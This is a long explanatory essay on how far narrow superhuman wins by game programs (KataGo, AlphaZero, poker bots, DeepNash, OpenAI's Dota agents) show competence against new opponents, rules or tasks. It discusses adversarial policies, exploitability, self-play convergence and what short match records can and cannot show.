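# What narrow superhuman performance shows about competence outside the training setting

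## Narrow wins and the three ways of leaving the training setting

A game-playing program is superhuman when it beats the best human players. Chess programs reached that level in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion. Go programs followed in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Both were narrow wins, meaning performance above the best humans on one task under stated conditions. The evidence is mixed on how much a narrow win shows about a program's competence under other conditions.

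KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, plays far better than any professional. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games, with KataGo running at a setting well above the best human level. A team member who was a novice at Go then beat the second program. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and finished at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

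KataGo, a program stronger than every professional, loses nearly every game to a strategy that beginners can defeat. This could not happen if skill at Go were a single quantity and the player with more of it always won. KataGo's victories over strong players must therefore be evidence of something narrower than general skill at Go.

### Go in brief

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the rules common in computer Go, each side counts its stones plus the empty points it has surrounded, and White adds a few points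 (komi) as compensation for moving second.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, which players call eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but cannot fill either while the other is open. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is normally dead, even while its stones remain on the board. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will live, and misjudging a large group can decide the game. The program that beats KataGo wins this way, by capturing one very large group.

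When two players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones on the board, usually between two and nine. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for a difference of roughly one rank.

### How a game agent chooses a move

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses. The core of a modern game agent is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters (adjustable numbers) are set by training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the design that most later systems follow. Its program, AlphaZero, has a network that takes a board position and returns a probability, *p*, for each possible move and a single number, *v*, that estimates the result of the game from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a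 win). People often speak of a policy network and a value network, although in AlphaZero and KataGo one network produces both outputs.

The agent does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first searches. Each step of the search starts from the current position and follows a line of possible moves until it arrives at a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates its averages for every move along the line. In the version that Wang and colleagues set out, the search picks the next move to follow by looking for the highest value of

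Q(m) + α · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m))

Here Q(m) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move m, P(m) is the network's probability for m, N is the number of positions examined below the current one, n(m) is the number examined after m, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns the search mirrors the formula, so it follows replies that are bad for the agent. The first term favours moves that look good so far, and the second favours moves with a high network probability that the search has examined little. When the search ends, the agent generally plays the move it has examined most. The number of positions examined per move is called the number of visits, and more visits nearly always mean stronger play.

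Search can correct the network's mistakes, but the network's probabilities also affect which moves the search tries. With α = 1 and N = 100, a move with probability 0.4 and 60 visits gets a bonus of about 0.07, while an unvisited move with probability 0.001 gets 0.01. If the network mistakenly gives the winning move a probability near zero, the search may take a very long time to try it. If the network also misjudges the positions that follow, trying the move does not help much.

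The training games come from self-play, in which the agent improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero started with random parameters and the rules of the game. It played both sides, searching before every move, and recorded the final result *z* as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusted the parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows as the forecast *v* gets further from the actual result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach π, the distribution of moves from the search. The third keeps the parameters small. Since a search usually finds better moves than the network alone, a network that imitates the search gets stronger, which makes the next round of searches stronger too.

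KataGo learns through the same loop, and the network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million self-play games. Those games, including their rules and opponents, are its training setting, and the opponent was always KataGo itself. Once training stops, developers usually release the agent with its network frozen. It no longer learns, so it repeats a mistake no matter how many games it loses that way.

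### What "superhuman" measures

Matches against top players are the most direct evidence, but they are short. ELF OpenGo, another open-source Go program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues point out that even this record only supports a win rate above about 83% at the 95% confidence level.

Elo ratings allow finer comparisons. A player who is D points ahead should score about 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, so a 400-point lead means winning roughly ten games in eleven. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating through a chain of comparisons, from professionals to ELF OpenGo to an early KataGo network to the newest one. Without any search, the newest network was rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. Its rating was about 3,060 with 8 visits per move and about 4,500 with 512, compared with 3,845 for the best human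 at the time. KataGo's network is therefore superhuman only when combined with enough search.

Each step in that chain depends on results being transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The adversary that beats KataGo is an exception. Its 97.3% win rate implies an Elo rating more than 600 points above KataGo's, and therefore far above that of any human who has ever played, but it plays at a beginner's level. Elo ratings summarise average-case performance well, meaning how players fare against the usual range of opponents. They are a poor guide to worst-case performance, meaning how a player does against whichever opponent suits it least.

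Sometimes the evidence for superhuman performance comes from matches without human players. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against other programs, at one minute per move. It won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish. Against Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess), it won 90 and lost 8, and in Go it beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40. The inference that AlphaZero is superhuman is sound, because programs of this class had already surpassed people. But AlphaZero faced only one opponent each in chess, shogi and Go, and none of them searched for its weaknesses.

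People look for weaknesses in a program if they get the chance. Wang and colleagues advise caution about rankings from public Go servers because a human can play the same unchanging bot many times and adjust to it. A professional who plays a program for only five games has no such opportunity.

The result of a match depends on its conditions as much as on the opponent. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞. Shin had two handicap stones and five hours on the clock, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued the two stones at around 17 points. According to *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), from the teaching site Go Magic, the match was played on these terms because humans can no longer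 compete with the top programs on an even footing. Shin's win helps measure the gap between human and program, but it is not evidence that the gap has closed.

### Opponents, rules and tasks

An agent can leave its training setting by meeting an unfamiliar opponent, facing changed rules or scenery, or taking on a different task. Experiments usually test only one of these three ways, and success in one is weak evidence about the others.

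With an unfamiliar opponent, the board, rules and goal stay the same, but different positions come up because the opponent makes moves that the agent's training partners never made, as happened to KataGo. Self-play only visits the positions that two copies of the same strong player tend to reach, so even a program that can beat everyone may not have seen every kind of position that matters. An adversary is an agent trained only to beat one particular victim, and that training encourages it to steer the game toward other positions.

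The game itself can also change, in its rules or its scenery. A new scoring rule or a larger board can change which move is best. A different background colour in a video game doesn't, so a competent player should ignore it. Whether a change takes an agent outside its training setting depends on what the training contained, and this is easy to misjudge. KataGo's training was broader than ordinary tournament Go. It mixed several scoring and capture rules, which the network receives as part of its input, varied the komi at random, and used boards from 7 by 7 up to 19 by 19, with only about 35% of games on the full-size board. A 13-by-13 game with an odd komi is therefore within KataGo's training setting, while a 25-by-25 game is outside it. Training also included handicap games, so Shin's two-stone handicap made the match closer but didn't take KataGo outside its training setting.

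A different task has its own goal, and usually its own observations and actions. For a Go program, chess and translating a letter are both different tasks. Many game agents can't be tested on a different task at all. A chess network, for example, outputs probabilities for chess moves, and none of its outputs corresponds to placing a Go stone.

A system can cope with one of these changes and fail at another. KataGo trained with varied rules and board sizes, but that did not protect it from an unusual opponent, and the adversary wins games on boards of 12 by 12 and larger. Conversely, a table listing the best move for every possible Go position would never lose through a bad move, whatever its opponent did. But it would have no entries for chess, and if even one rule of Go changed, some of its entries would be wrong, with nothing in the table to show which.

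### The agent and the method

Claims that a system is "general" often conflate the trained agent with the method that produced it. AlphaZero is the standard example. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in chess after four hours of training, Elmo in shogi after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in Go after eight. Earlier champion programs in chess and shogi had relied on years of hand-tuning for a single game, so AlphaZero's method was much more general.

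But the team trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters and running for 700,000 training steps, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the self-play games. To go from chess to Go, the researchers had to supply the new rules and a new encoding of the board and moves, then repeat the whole training without using anything the chess network had learned. The claim that AlphaZero can master chess, shogi and Go is therefore true only of the method, since each agent it produced plays one game.

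The generality of a training method and the generality of the agent it produces can also vary independently. KataGo's method is in one respect less general than AlphaZero's, because its designers added hand-made inputs that only make sense in Go, such as a marker for stones threatened by a common capturing sequence. But the resulting agent handles more rule sets and board sizes than an agent trained on only one version of the game.

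Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know mostly how general the agent is, because they will be using that agent when conditions change. The generality of the method matters more for forecasting what developers could build next. But the evidence from AlphaZero covers only three two-player board games, in which both sides see the whole board and the program has the exact rules to search with, so an argument from AlphaZero to general ability needs much more support.

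## What training by self-play can and cannot guarantee

Self-play removes many weaknesses, because an agent that plays both sides can find ways of beating itself and then learn to prevent them. It is not guaranteed to remove all of them. The convergence proofs for self-play assume conditions that programs like KataGo do not meet, and a low error rate in training only limits an agent's errors in positions that come up often in training.

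### Errors in rarely visited positions

Training reduces an agent's average error over the positions that come up in its own games. Let d(s) be the share of those positions that are of kind s, and e(s) the agent's error rate on that kind. The average error in training is then Σ d(s)·e(s). A new opponent leads the agent into a different mix of positions, q, and the average error becomes

Σ q(s)·e(s) = Σ [q(s)/d(s)]·d(s)·e(s) ≤ C · Σ d(s)·e(s)

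where C is the largest value of q(s)/d(s) for any kind of position. Researchers call C a concentrability coefficient. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to measure how far a dataset is from the situations that the best policy would meet.

Suppose an agent is wrong on 0.1% of the positions in its training games. It could still be wrong on every position of a kind that makes up 0.05% of the total, since those would be only half of its errors. If a new opponent raised that kind to 1% of positions, C would be 20 and the formula would cap the error rate at 2%. If the opponent could make every position one of that kind, C would be 2,000 and the cap would be 200%, which doesn't limit the error rate. Where d is zero, C is infinite.

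Neural networks often do well on positions they have never seen, and a Go program has to, because almost every full game of Go is new. But we can't tell from a low training error which unfamiliar positions the network handles well.

Developers add random moves to self-play partly to widen the range of positions the system trains on. This helps more with single unusual moves than with long plans made of them. If random exploration produced a particular unusual move one time in a hundred, a plan that needed ten such moves in a row would come up about once in 10^20 games. KataGo's training included 57 million games.

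*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows how much the training data must cover when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games. In its smallest example, one player picks the top or bottom row of a table and wants a high number, while the other picks the left or right column and wants a low one. The recorded values are 0.25 at top left, 0.5 at top right and 0.75 at bottom right, but nobody played bottom left. The best play for both sides is top left if the missing number is 0, and bottom right if it is 1. More data from the same three cells cannot determine which number is missing.

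Records of perfect play by both sides are not enough to identify perfect play. Cui and Du prove that in general the data must also cover games in which one side plays perfectly and the other plays any other way, however foolish. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that some games need less than this. The result applies to self-play only by analogy, because a self-play agent keeps generating new games and can fill gaps in its data. Still, two strong copies of an agent rarely play foolishly, so their games contain few examples of how to answer foolish play.

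### Exploitability and Nash equilibrium

An agent's exploitability is how much the best possible counter-strategy gains against it, compared with perfect play. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the formula for a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss:

exploitability = ½ [max J(x, π₂) − min J(π₁, y)]

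J is the first player's average payoff. The maximum is over every strategy x available to the first player, and the minimum is over every strategy y available to the second. The result is how much an ideal opponent would win on average if it played each side half the time.

Rock-paper-scissors is an example, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, so they gain 0.1 per game on average. Always playing rock would gain 0 and always playing scissors would lose 0.1, so no opponent can average more than 0.1 against this player.

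| Strategy | Average score against a copy | Average score against the best opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |

All three players score zero against a copy of themselves, as any player must in a symmetric game, so these scores give no information about how exploitable each player is.

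A pair of strategies with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates sides will at least break even on average against anyone. But an equilibrium strategy may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who always chose paper would win every game.

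In games like chess and Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, both sides see everything and take turns, so perfect play does not require randomness. Exploitability is a crude measure in such games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The paper proposes looking at how hard the exploit is to find. Its method freezes the agent and trains an opponent against it, which is possible because the opponent can treat a frozen agent as part of the environment. Whatever the trained opponent wins is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. The KataGo adversary gives a lower bound of this kind.

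### When self-play reaches an equilibrium

The simplest form of self-play, in which each new agent learns only to beat the latest version, can fail completely. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock is replaced by one that always plays paper, then by one that always plays scissors, and then by one that plays rock again. A developer who tested each version against the previous one would see a 100% win rate every time, even though each version would lose every game to an opponent that played the right counter.

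In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which each new strategy is the best response to the average of all earlier strategies, not just the latest. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of that average approaches zero as the rounds continue. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the individual strategies keep changing, but their average approaches playing each move one third of the time.

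Wang and colleagues cite this result as a reason one might have expected KataGo to be robust, but practical self-play differs from fictitious play in several ways. A neural network takes small steps towards better moves and may never find the best response. Training stops after a finite number of games. Developers usually release the latest network, but the proof covers the average of all versions.

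Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also suggest, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, that an agent whose only opponent has the same strength and reasoning may have little reason to explore. It could settle into a local equilibrium, in which both copies misjudge some kind of position and neither punishes the other for it. This hypothesis remained after the team ruled out one type of network as the cause of KataGo's weakness. It fits the coverage argument well, but nobody has directly shown that it is the cause.

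### Non-transitivity and skill

In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest non-transitive game, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. If the strategies in a game mostly formed such cycles, each new version of an agent could beat the previous one forever without the agent improving overall. Self-play can therefore make steady progress only in games where skill is mostly transitive.

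Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, claim that the games people enjoy have this property at high levels of skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and non-transitivity as its width. The bottom is a point because the worst strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because it contains many styles that beat one another in cycles. The cycles shrink towards the top, where the outcome depends mostly on skill.

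"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the top can be extremely wide. If players can use their early moves to transmit a code number while either side can still win, one can design strategies that exchange numbers, look up in a table who is supposed to win, and play accordingly, deliberately losing if necessary. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. In Go, each player has about 180 points on their half of the board, enough to transmit roughly 1,000 bits, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, though nobody would play them in earnest.

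The evidence that cycles shrink near the top is empirical. Czarnecki and colleagues created around 1,000 agents for each game by varying the search depth and random seeds of standard search programs and adding some programs that try to lose. They found the spinning-top shape in all of the real games they examined, although they used a 3-by-3 board for Go. Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used a billion game records and found that non-transitivity was highest around the most common rating and lower above and below it. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same for xiangqi (Chinese chess).

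These samples consist of people and programs that play (or try to lose) against opponents in general. None of the programs that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled was an adversary built to exploit a particular opponent. So the evidence supports transitivity among the players one is likely to meet, which concerns average-case performance, but it is weak evidence about the worst case.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. In the strictest version of Czarnecki and colleagues' model, a game divides into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle can't cross between layers, so KataGo would have to share a layer with the amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues do not expect real games to fit this version, and they use a looser definition for their measurements. But Wang and colleagues take the cycle as evidence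 that Go remains substantially non-transitive at superhuman strength.

### Populations of opponents

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training against a varied enough population avoids the cycles that training against a single opponent can cause. In the layered model, a new strategy that beats every member of a complete layer must belong to a higher layer, so training can't cycle. In experiments on their sampled games, small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest strategies. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a related idea. Its training league included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

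The guarantee is hard to use in a large game. A layer containing the giant Go cycle would have at least 2^1000 members, too many for any population to cover. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search and imitation of human games let training start well above the widest part of the spinning top, where fewer opponents should be enough. But they note that nobody can know how many are needed without examining the whole game tree.

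A method called double oracle starts with a small population of strategies, computes the equilibrium mixture among them, trains a best response to that mixture, adds the response to the population and repeats. The exploitability of the mixture eventually falls to zero. According to Rudolph and colleagues, the difficulty is that the method is slow, because each round requires solving an entire learning problem and the number of rounds can be very large.

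### Counterfactual regret minimisation and the poker programs

Researchers have taken exploitability most seriously in poker, because hidden cards let opponents exploit predictable play. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Regret is how much more a player would have earned by choosing differently. Someone who plays rock and loses to paper has a regret of 2 for not playing scissors and 1 for not playing paper. CFR plays the game against itself many times, adds up the regrets at every decision point, and shifts probability towards the actions with the highest totals. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium.

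This guarantee has held in practice for heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker that people actually play, with two players, fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. In 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved it, using more than 900 processor-years and 11 terabytes to store the strategy. The no-limit version allows bets of any size and has more than 10^160 decision points. Its leading programs at the time applied CFR to a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then matched each real situation to the nearest simplified one, so the convergence proof applied only to the simplified game.

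Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how exploitable such programs are. Their attacker, local best response, is given the program's action probabilities. It uses them to calculate how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible private hands, then looks one action ahead, assuming that nobody bets again. Since this is a legal way to play poker, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

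Poker losses are usually measured in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. Folding every hand loses 750. Each of the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested lost more than 3,180 to the attacker, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Yet these programs were among the best in the world, and fewer than 24 units had separated the top three in their matches with one another. Slumbot had beaten a program called Act1 in competition, but Act1 was less exploitable.

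Another test used a program that distinguished every hand but had trained with only a few bet sizes. An opponent limited to those sizes could win only 90 units from it, but one that could choose from 56 sizes won about 2,400. The program was close to an equilibrium in its training setting and very far from one when more bet sizes were allowed, even though the cards and the aim of the game were unchanged.

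Later programs have done better, though it is hard to say by how much. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that recomputes its strategy as a hand unfolds. The same attacker could not exploit it and lost over 350 units a hand. DeepStack may be hard to exploit, or a one-step attacker may be too simple to find its weaknesses. The attacker has missed weaknesses before. It lost 536 units to the program with few bet sizes when it kept to those sizes, even though a perfect opponent would have won 90. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports that a stronger attacker won considerably more from a newer Slumbot than local best response did.

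Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that their equilibrium-based program beat Slumbot by about 194 units a hand. That is a very large margin between strong programs, but the 2016 findings show that a match result can reveal little about exploitability.

### Regularised learning in Stratego

In Stratego each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are about 10^66 possible pairs of starting arrangements, far too many for the methods that work in poker. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that instead changes the learning process to stop it from cycling.

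The method changes the rewards with the help of a reference policy. If a player takes action a and the opponent takes action b, the player's reward becomes

r − η·log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + η·log[π′(b)/π′_ref(b)]

Here r is the ordinary reward, π is the player's policy and π′ the opponent's, and η sets the strength of the change. Each player loses reward for favouring an action more than the reference does, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. Learning in this modified game converges to a single point. That point is not an equilibrium of the original game, so the method uses it as the new reference and repeats the process. The sequence of points converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

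Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. At equilibrium, both players show heads 50% of the time. With a reference policy of 99.9% heads and η = 0.2, the first round settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other, and later rounds move both towards 50%.

The proof covers this idealised procedure. DeepNash approximates it with a neural network, runs each stage for a fixed number of steps, and then uses separate rules to remove low-probability actions and obvious mistakes. Perolat and colleagues could not check how close the result is to equilibrium, because computing a best response in Stratego is intractable. Their evidence is that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players online and more than 97% of its games against older programs.

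The guarantee depends on the details of the regularisation. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, note that magnetic mirror descent, a popular relative that keeps its reference fixed, is proven to converge only to a point that is still somewhat exploitable. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) explains that the remaining exploitability disappears if the reference slowly follows the agent or if η shrinks over time. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, weakened the regularisation over the course of training Ataraxos, the program that later beat the most decorated human Stratego player.

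### Proofs and measured exploitability

A proof that a method eventually converges does not show that it gets close with a realistic amount of computation. Rudolph and colleagues tested this on five games that are large by research standards but small enough for exact calculation, such as versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, they compared ordinary policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to good results, with methods that had stronger theoretical support, including DeepNash's method and others based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. The ordinary methods matched or beat all the others.

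This does not vindicate naive self-play, because the ordinary methods strongly encouraged randomness and limited the size of each update, which has much the same effect as DeepNash's regularisation. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of the five games are alike, that they tested only one version of each rival method, and that every run stopped at 10 million steps.

There is some direct evidence that continued self-play lowers exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent for the bluffing game liar's poker. Opponents trained to beat it won about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. These figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so the later versions may have had weaknesses that were harder to find.

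For large games, match results are often the main evidence available. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, prove that their method converges and measure its exploitability on small benchmark games, but for Battleship and no-limit hold'em they report average winnings against other programs. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a strategy game with hidden information. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18, and finished first in every weekly ranking during two months on a public server. This is better evidence than a short match because people had many chances to look for a weakness, but none of them had access to the agent's network to train an adversary against it.

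## Match records under restricted rules

Most claims of superhuman play rest on matches against people. In most of those matches, developers left out parts of the game, kept the match short or gave the human a handicap. Several of the winning programs later lost when people had more time or the conditions changed.

### The one-against-one Dota bot

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight on a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. Weak soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy automatically. Players collect gold and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. Some tournaments also include a one-against-one version.

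OpenAI trained an agent by self-play for the one-against-one version of Dota 2, and in August 2017 the agent beat several of the world's best players within five days. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the agent beat Blitz 3–0, CC&C 3–0, Pajkatt 2–1, Arteezy 10–0, Sumail 6–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0, all under standard tournament rules. Sumail, a leading one-against-one player, called the agent unbeatable.

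Pajkatt's single win came from buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early, then luring the bot into a fight and using the wand to heal. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never trained against anyone who bought a wand so early. OpenAI added the item to the training games, and the bot kept training between matches, so the scores from that week belong to several versions of the agent. These versions differed in strength. Sumail also played the version from 9 August, the day of Arteezy's ten defeats, and won two of three games.

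OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, the annual Dota world championship, where people played over 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means. Three methods worked. In the first, the player kept luring away the bot's creeps as they appeared, until dozens were chasing the player around the map and the bot's tower slowly fell. The second used a pair of items that made the player faster than the bot at the start, which allowed an early kill, and one more kill then won the game. The third was a difficult attack in the opening moments. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 landed it, whereas Arteezy, who had lost all ten games, was rated about 10,000.

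The game had not changed since the professional matches, but the opponents behaved differently. OpenAI expected to fix each weakness as it had with the wand, by adding the tactic to training. That would make the next version stronger, but someone has to find the tactic first.

### How much ten wins in ten games can show

Suppose an agent loses each game with probability p, whatever happened in earlier games. It then wins n games in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest loss rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

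p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten games this gives 0.26. A 10–0 score is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with an agent that loses about a quarter of its games. The bound falls slowly, at roughly 3/n, so it would take around 300 straight wins to show that the loss rate is below 1%. (This is a one-sided bound. The figure of 83% given earlier for ELF OpenGo's 20 wins is from a two-sided interval, and the one-sided version would be 86%.)

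Even this calculation assumes that the opponent doesn't learn. Suppose that before each game against a frozen agent, a player has a 5% chance of finding a tactic the agent can't answer, and that the player wins every game from then on. The agent would still have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of going unbeaten over ten games, but the player would have a 92% chance of finding the tactic within 50. The 26% bound does not apply to this agent, because its loss rate depends on how long the opponent has been playing it.

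Sumail's two wins against the 9 August version are consistent with Arteezy's ten losses, because different players have different chances of beating the same agent. A bound computed from one player's games therefore applies only to that player.

### OpenAI Five and its restrictions

OpenAI's next agent, OpenAI Five, played the team version of Dota, with a copy of the same network controlling each of its five heroes. In June 2018 it could play only a much reduced version of the game, and OpenAI restored most of the missing parts over the next ten months. The table below combines the rules OpenAI published that summer, The Register's match report, *Game over, machines*, and the final list in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

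| Part of the game | June 2018 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The same five on both sides | A pool of 18 from August 2018, and 17 of the game's 117 in April 2019 |
| Wards (items that reveal part of the map) | Absent | Present from August 2018 |
| Roshan (a monster that drops a powerful item) | Absent | Present from August 2018 |
| Couriers (units that carry items to heroes) | Five that nobody can kill | One that enemies can kill, from The International in late August 2018 |
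| Scan (a way to detect hidden enemies) | Absent | Present by April 2019 |
| Summoned units and illusions | Absent | Items that let a player control several units still absent in April 2019 |
| Agent's reaction time | 80 milliseconds | 200 from August 2018, and 217 on average in 2019 |

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five played a team whose members ranked in the top 0.05% of players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reports that the agent won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for the agent, which lost after 36 minutes.

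Before the third game, the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. The audience had chosen its heroes from the 18 it had trained with, so unfamiliar heroes don't explain the loss, and a human team might have lost with the same lineup. But the loss does show how much the first two results depended on the choice of heroes. In those games, OpenAI Five picked its own heroes by searching its win estimates for all 11 million possible matchups. Its estimate before the first game was 95%, although human observers thought the lineups were about even.

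OpenAI Five then lost both of its games at The International, to the professional team paiN Gaming and to a group of former Chinese professionals. According to The Register, OpenAI had switched to a single vulnerable courier only a few days earlier, and its engineers adjusted the agent's rewards overnight between the two games. In the second game the agent started well and the sides were level after 23 minutes, but the humans gradually built a large lead in gold. This fits Berner and colleagues' account of the agent early in training, when it sought large group fights instead of accumulating resources, which led to quick wins or long losses.

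In April 2019 a later version beat OG, the winners of The International 2018, by two games to none. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to more training. The new version had used eight times as much computation and played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, up from 10,000. It won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost at The International. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, points out that OG was about 11th in one ranking by then, but that OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private. For these eight wins in eight games, the formula gives a maximum loss rate of 31%.

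The pool of 17 heroes was 15% of the full 117, but it allowed only about one in 4.6 billion of the possible matchups between two teams of five. OpenAI tried to extend the pool to 25. After several weeks the agent played the new heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players, and its play with them was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. OpenAI also dropped one hero, Lich, after a game update changed his abilities significantly. Hand-written scripts controlled the courier and decided the order in which heroes bought items.

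The win over OG still counts, since both teams played under the same limits. But professional Dota players also learn to handle all the heroes and to adapt when an update changes them, and the match did not test those skills.

### The Arena and its 99.4% average

After the match, N0tail, a member of OG, said that the team would win at least one game if they played five more, and that after 50 they would win very reliably. From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five online, in an event called Arena, to find out whether people could exploit the agent. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42.

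Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Many players left when they were losing, and some left right after hero selection. Without these games, the score is 4,075 to 42, still a 99.0% win rate. With this many games, the statistical uncertainty in that rate is small.

But the losses were not spread evenly. The bot lost to 29 teams, and GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that one team won ten times in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, the probability of ten straight wins starting at any given game would be about 4 in 10^23. Luck can't plausibly explain the streak, so this team must have had a much higher chance of winning than average.

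A team that won ten games against OpenAI Five has little effect on the overall win rate, which weights teams by how much they played. Ten games out of 7,257 change the rate by 0.14 percentage points. If a single team had found a tactic that always worked and used it ten times, OpenAI Five's win rate would still have been above 99%. The 99.4% figure is right for an opponent chosen at random, but the team that won ten times is more informative if opponents are expected to copy whatever works.

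Copying was possible because OpenAI had switched off learning for the event. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that everyone played the same version of the agent, and teams repeated whatever had worked for them. It took 459 games for a team to win, and only three teams had won after 1,000. The agent's loss rate seems to have been higher after that, though the numbers are so small that the difference could be chance.

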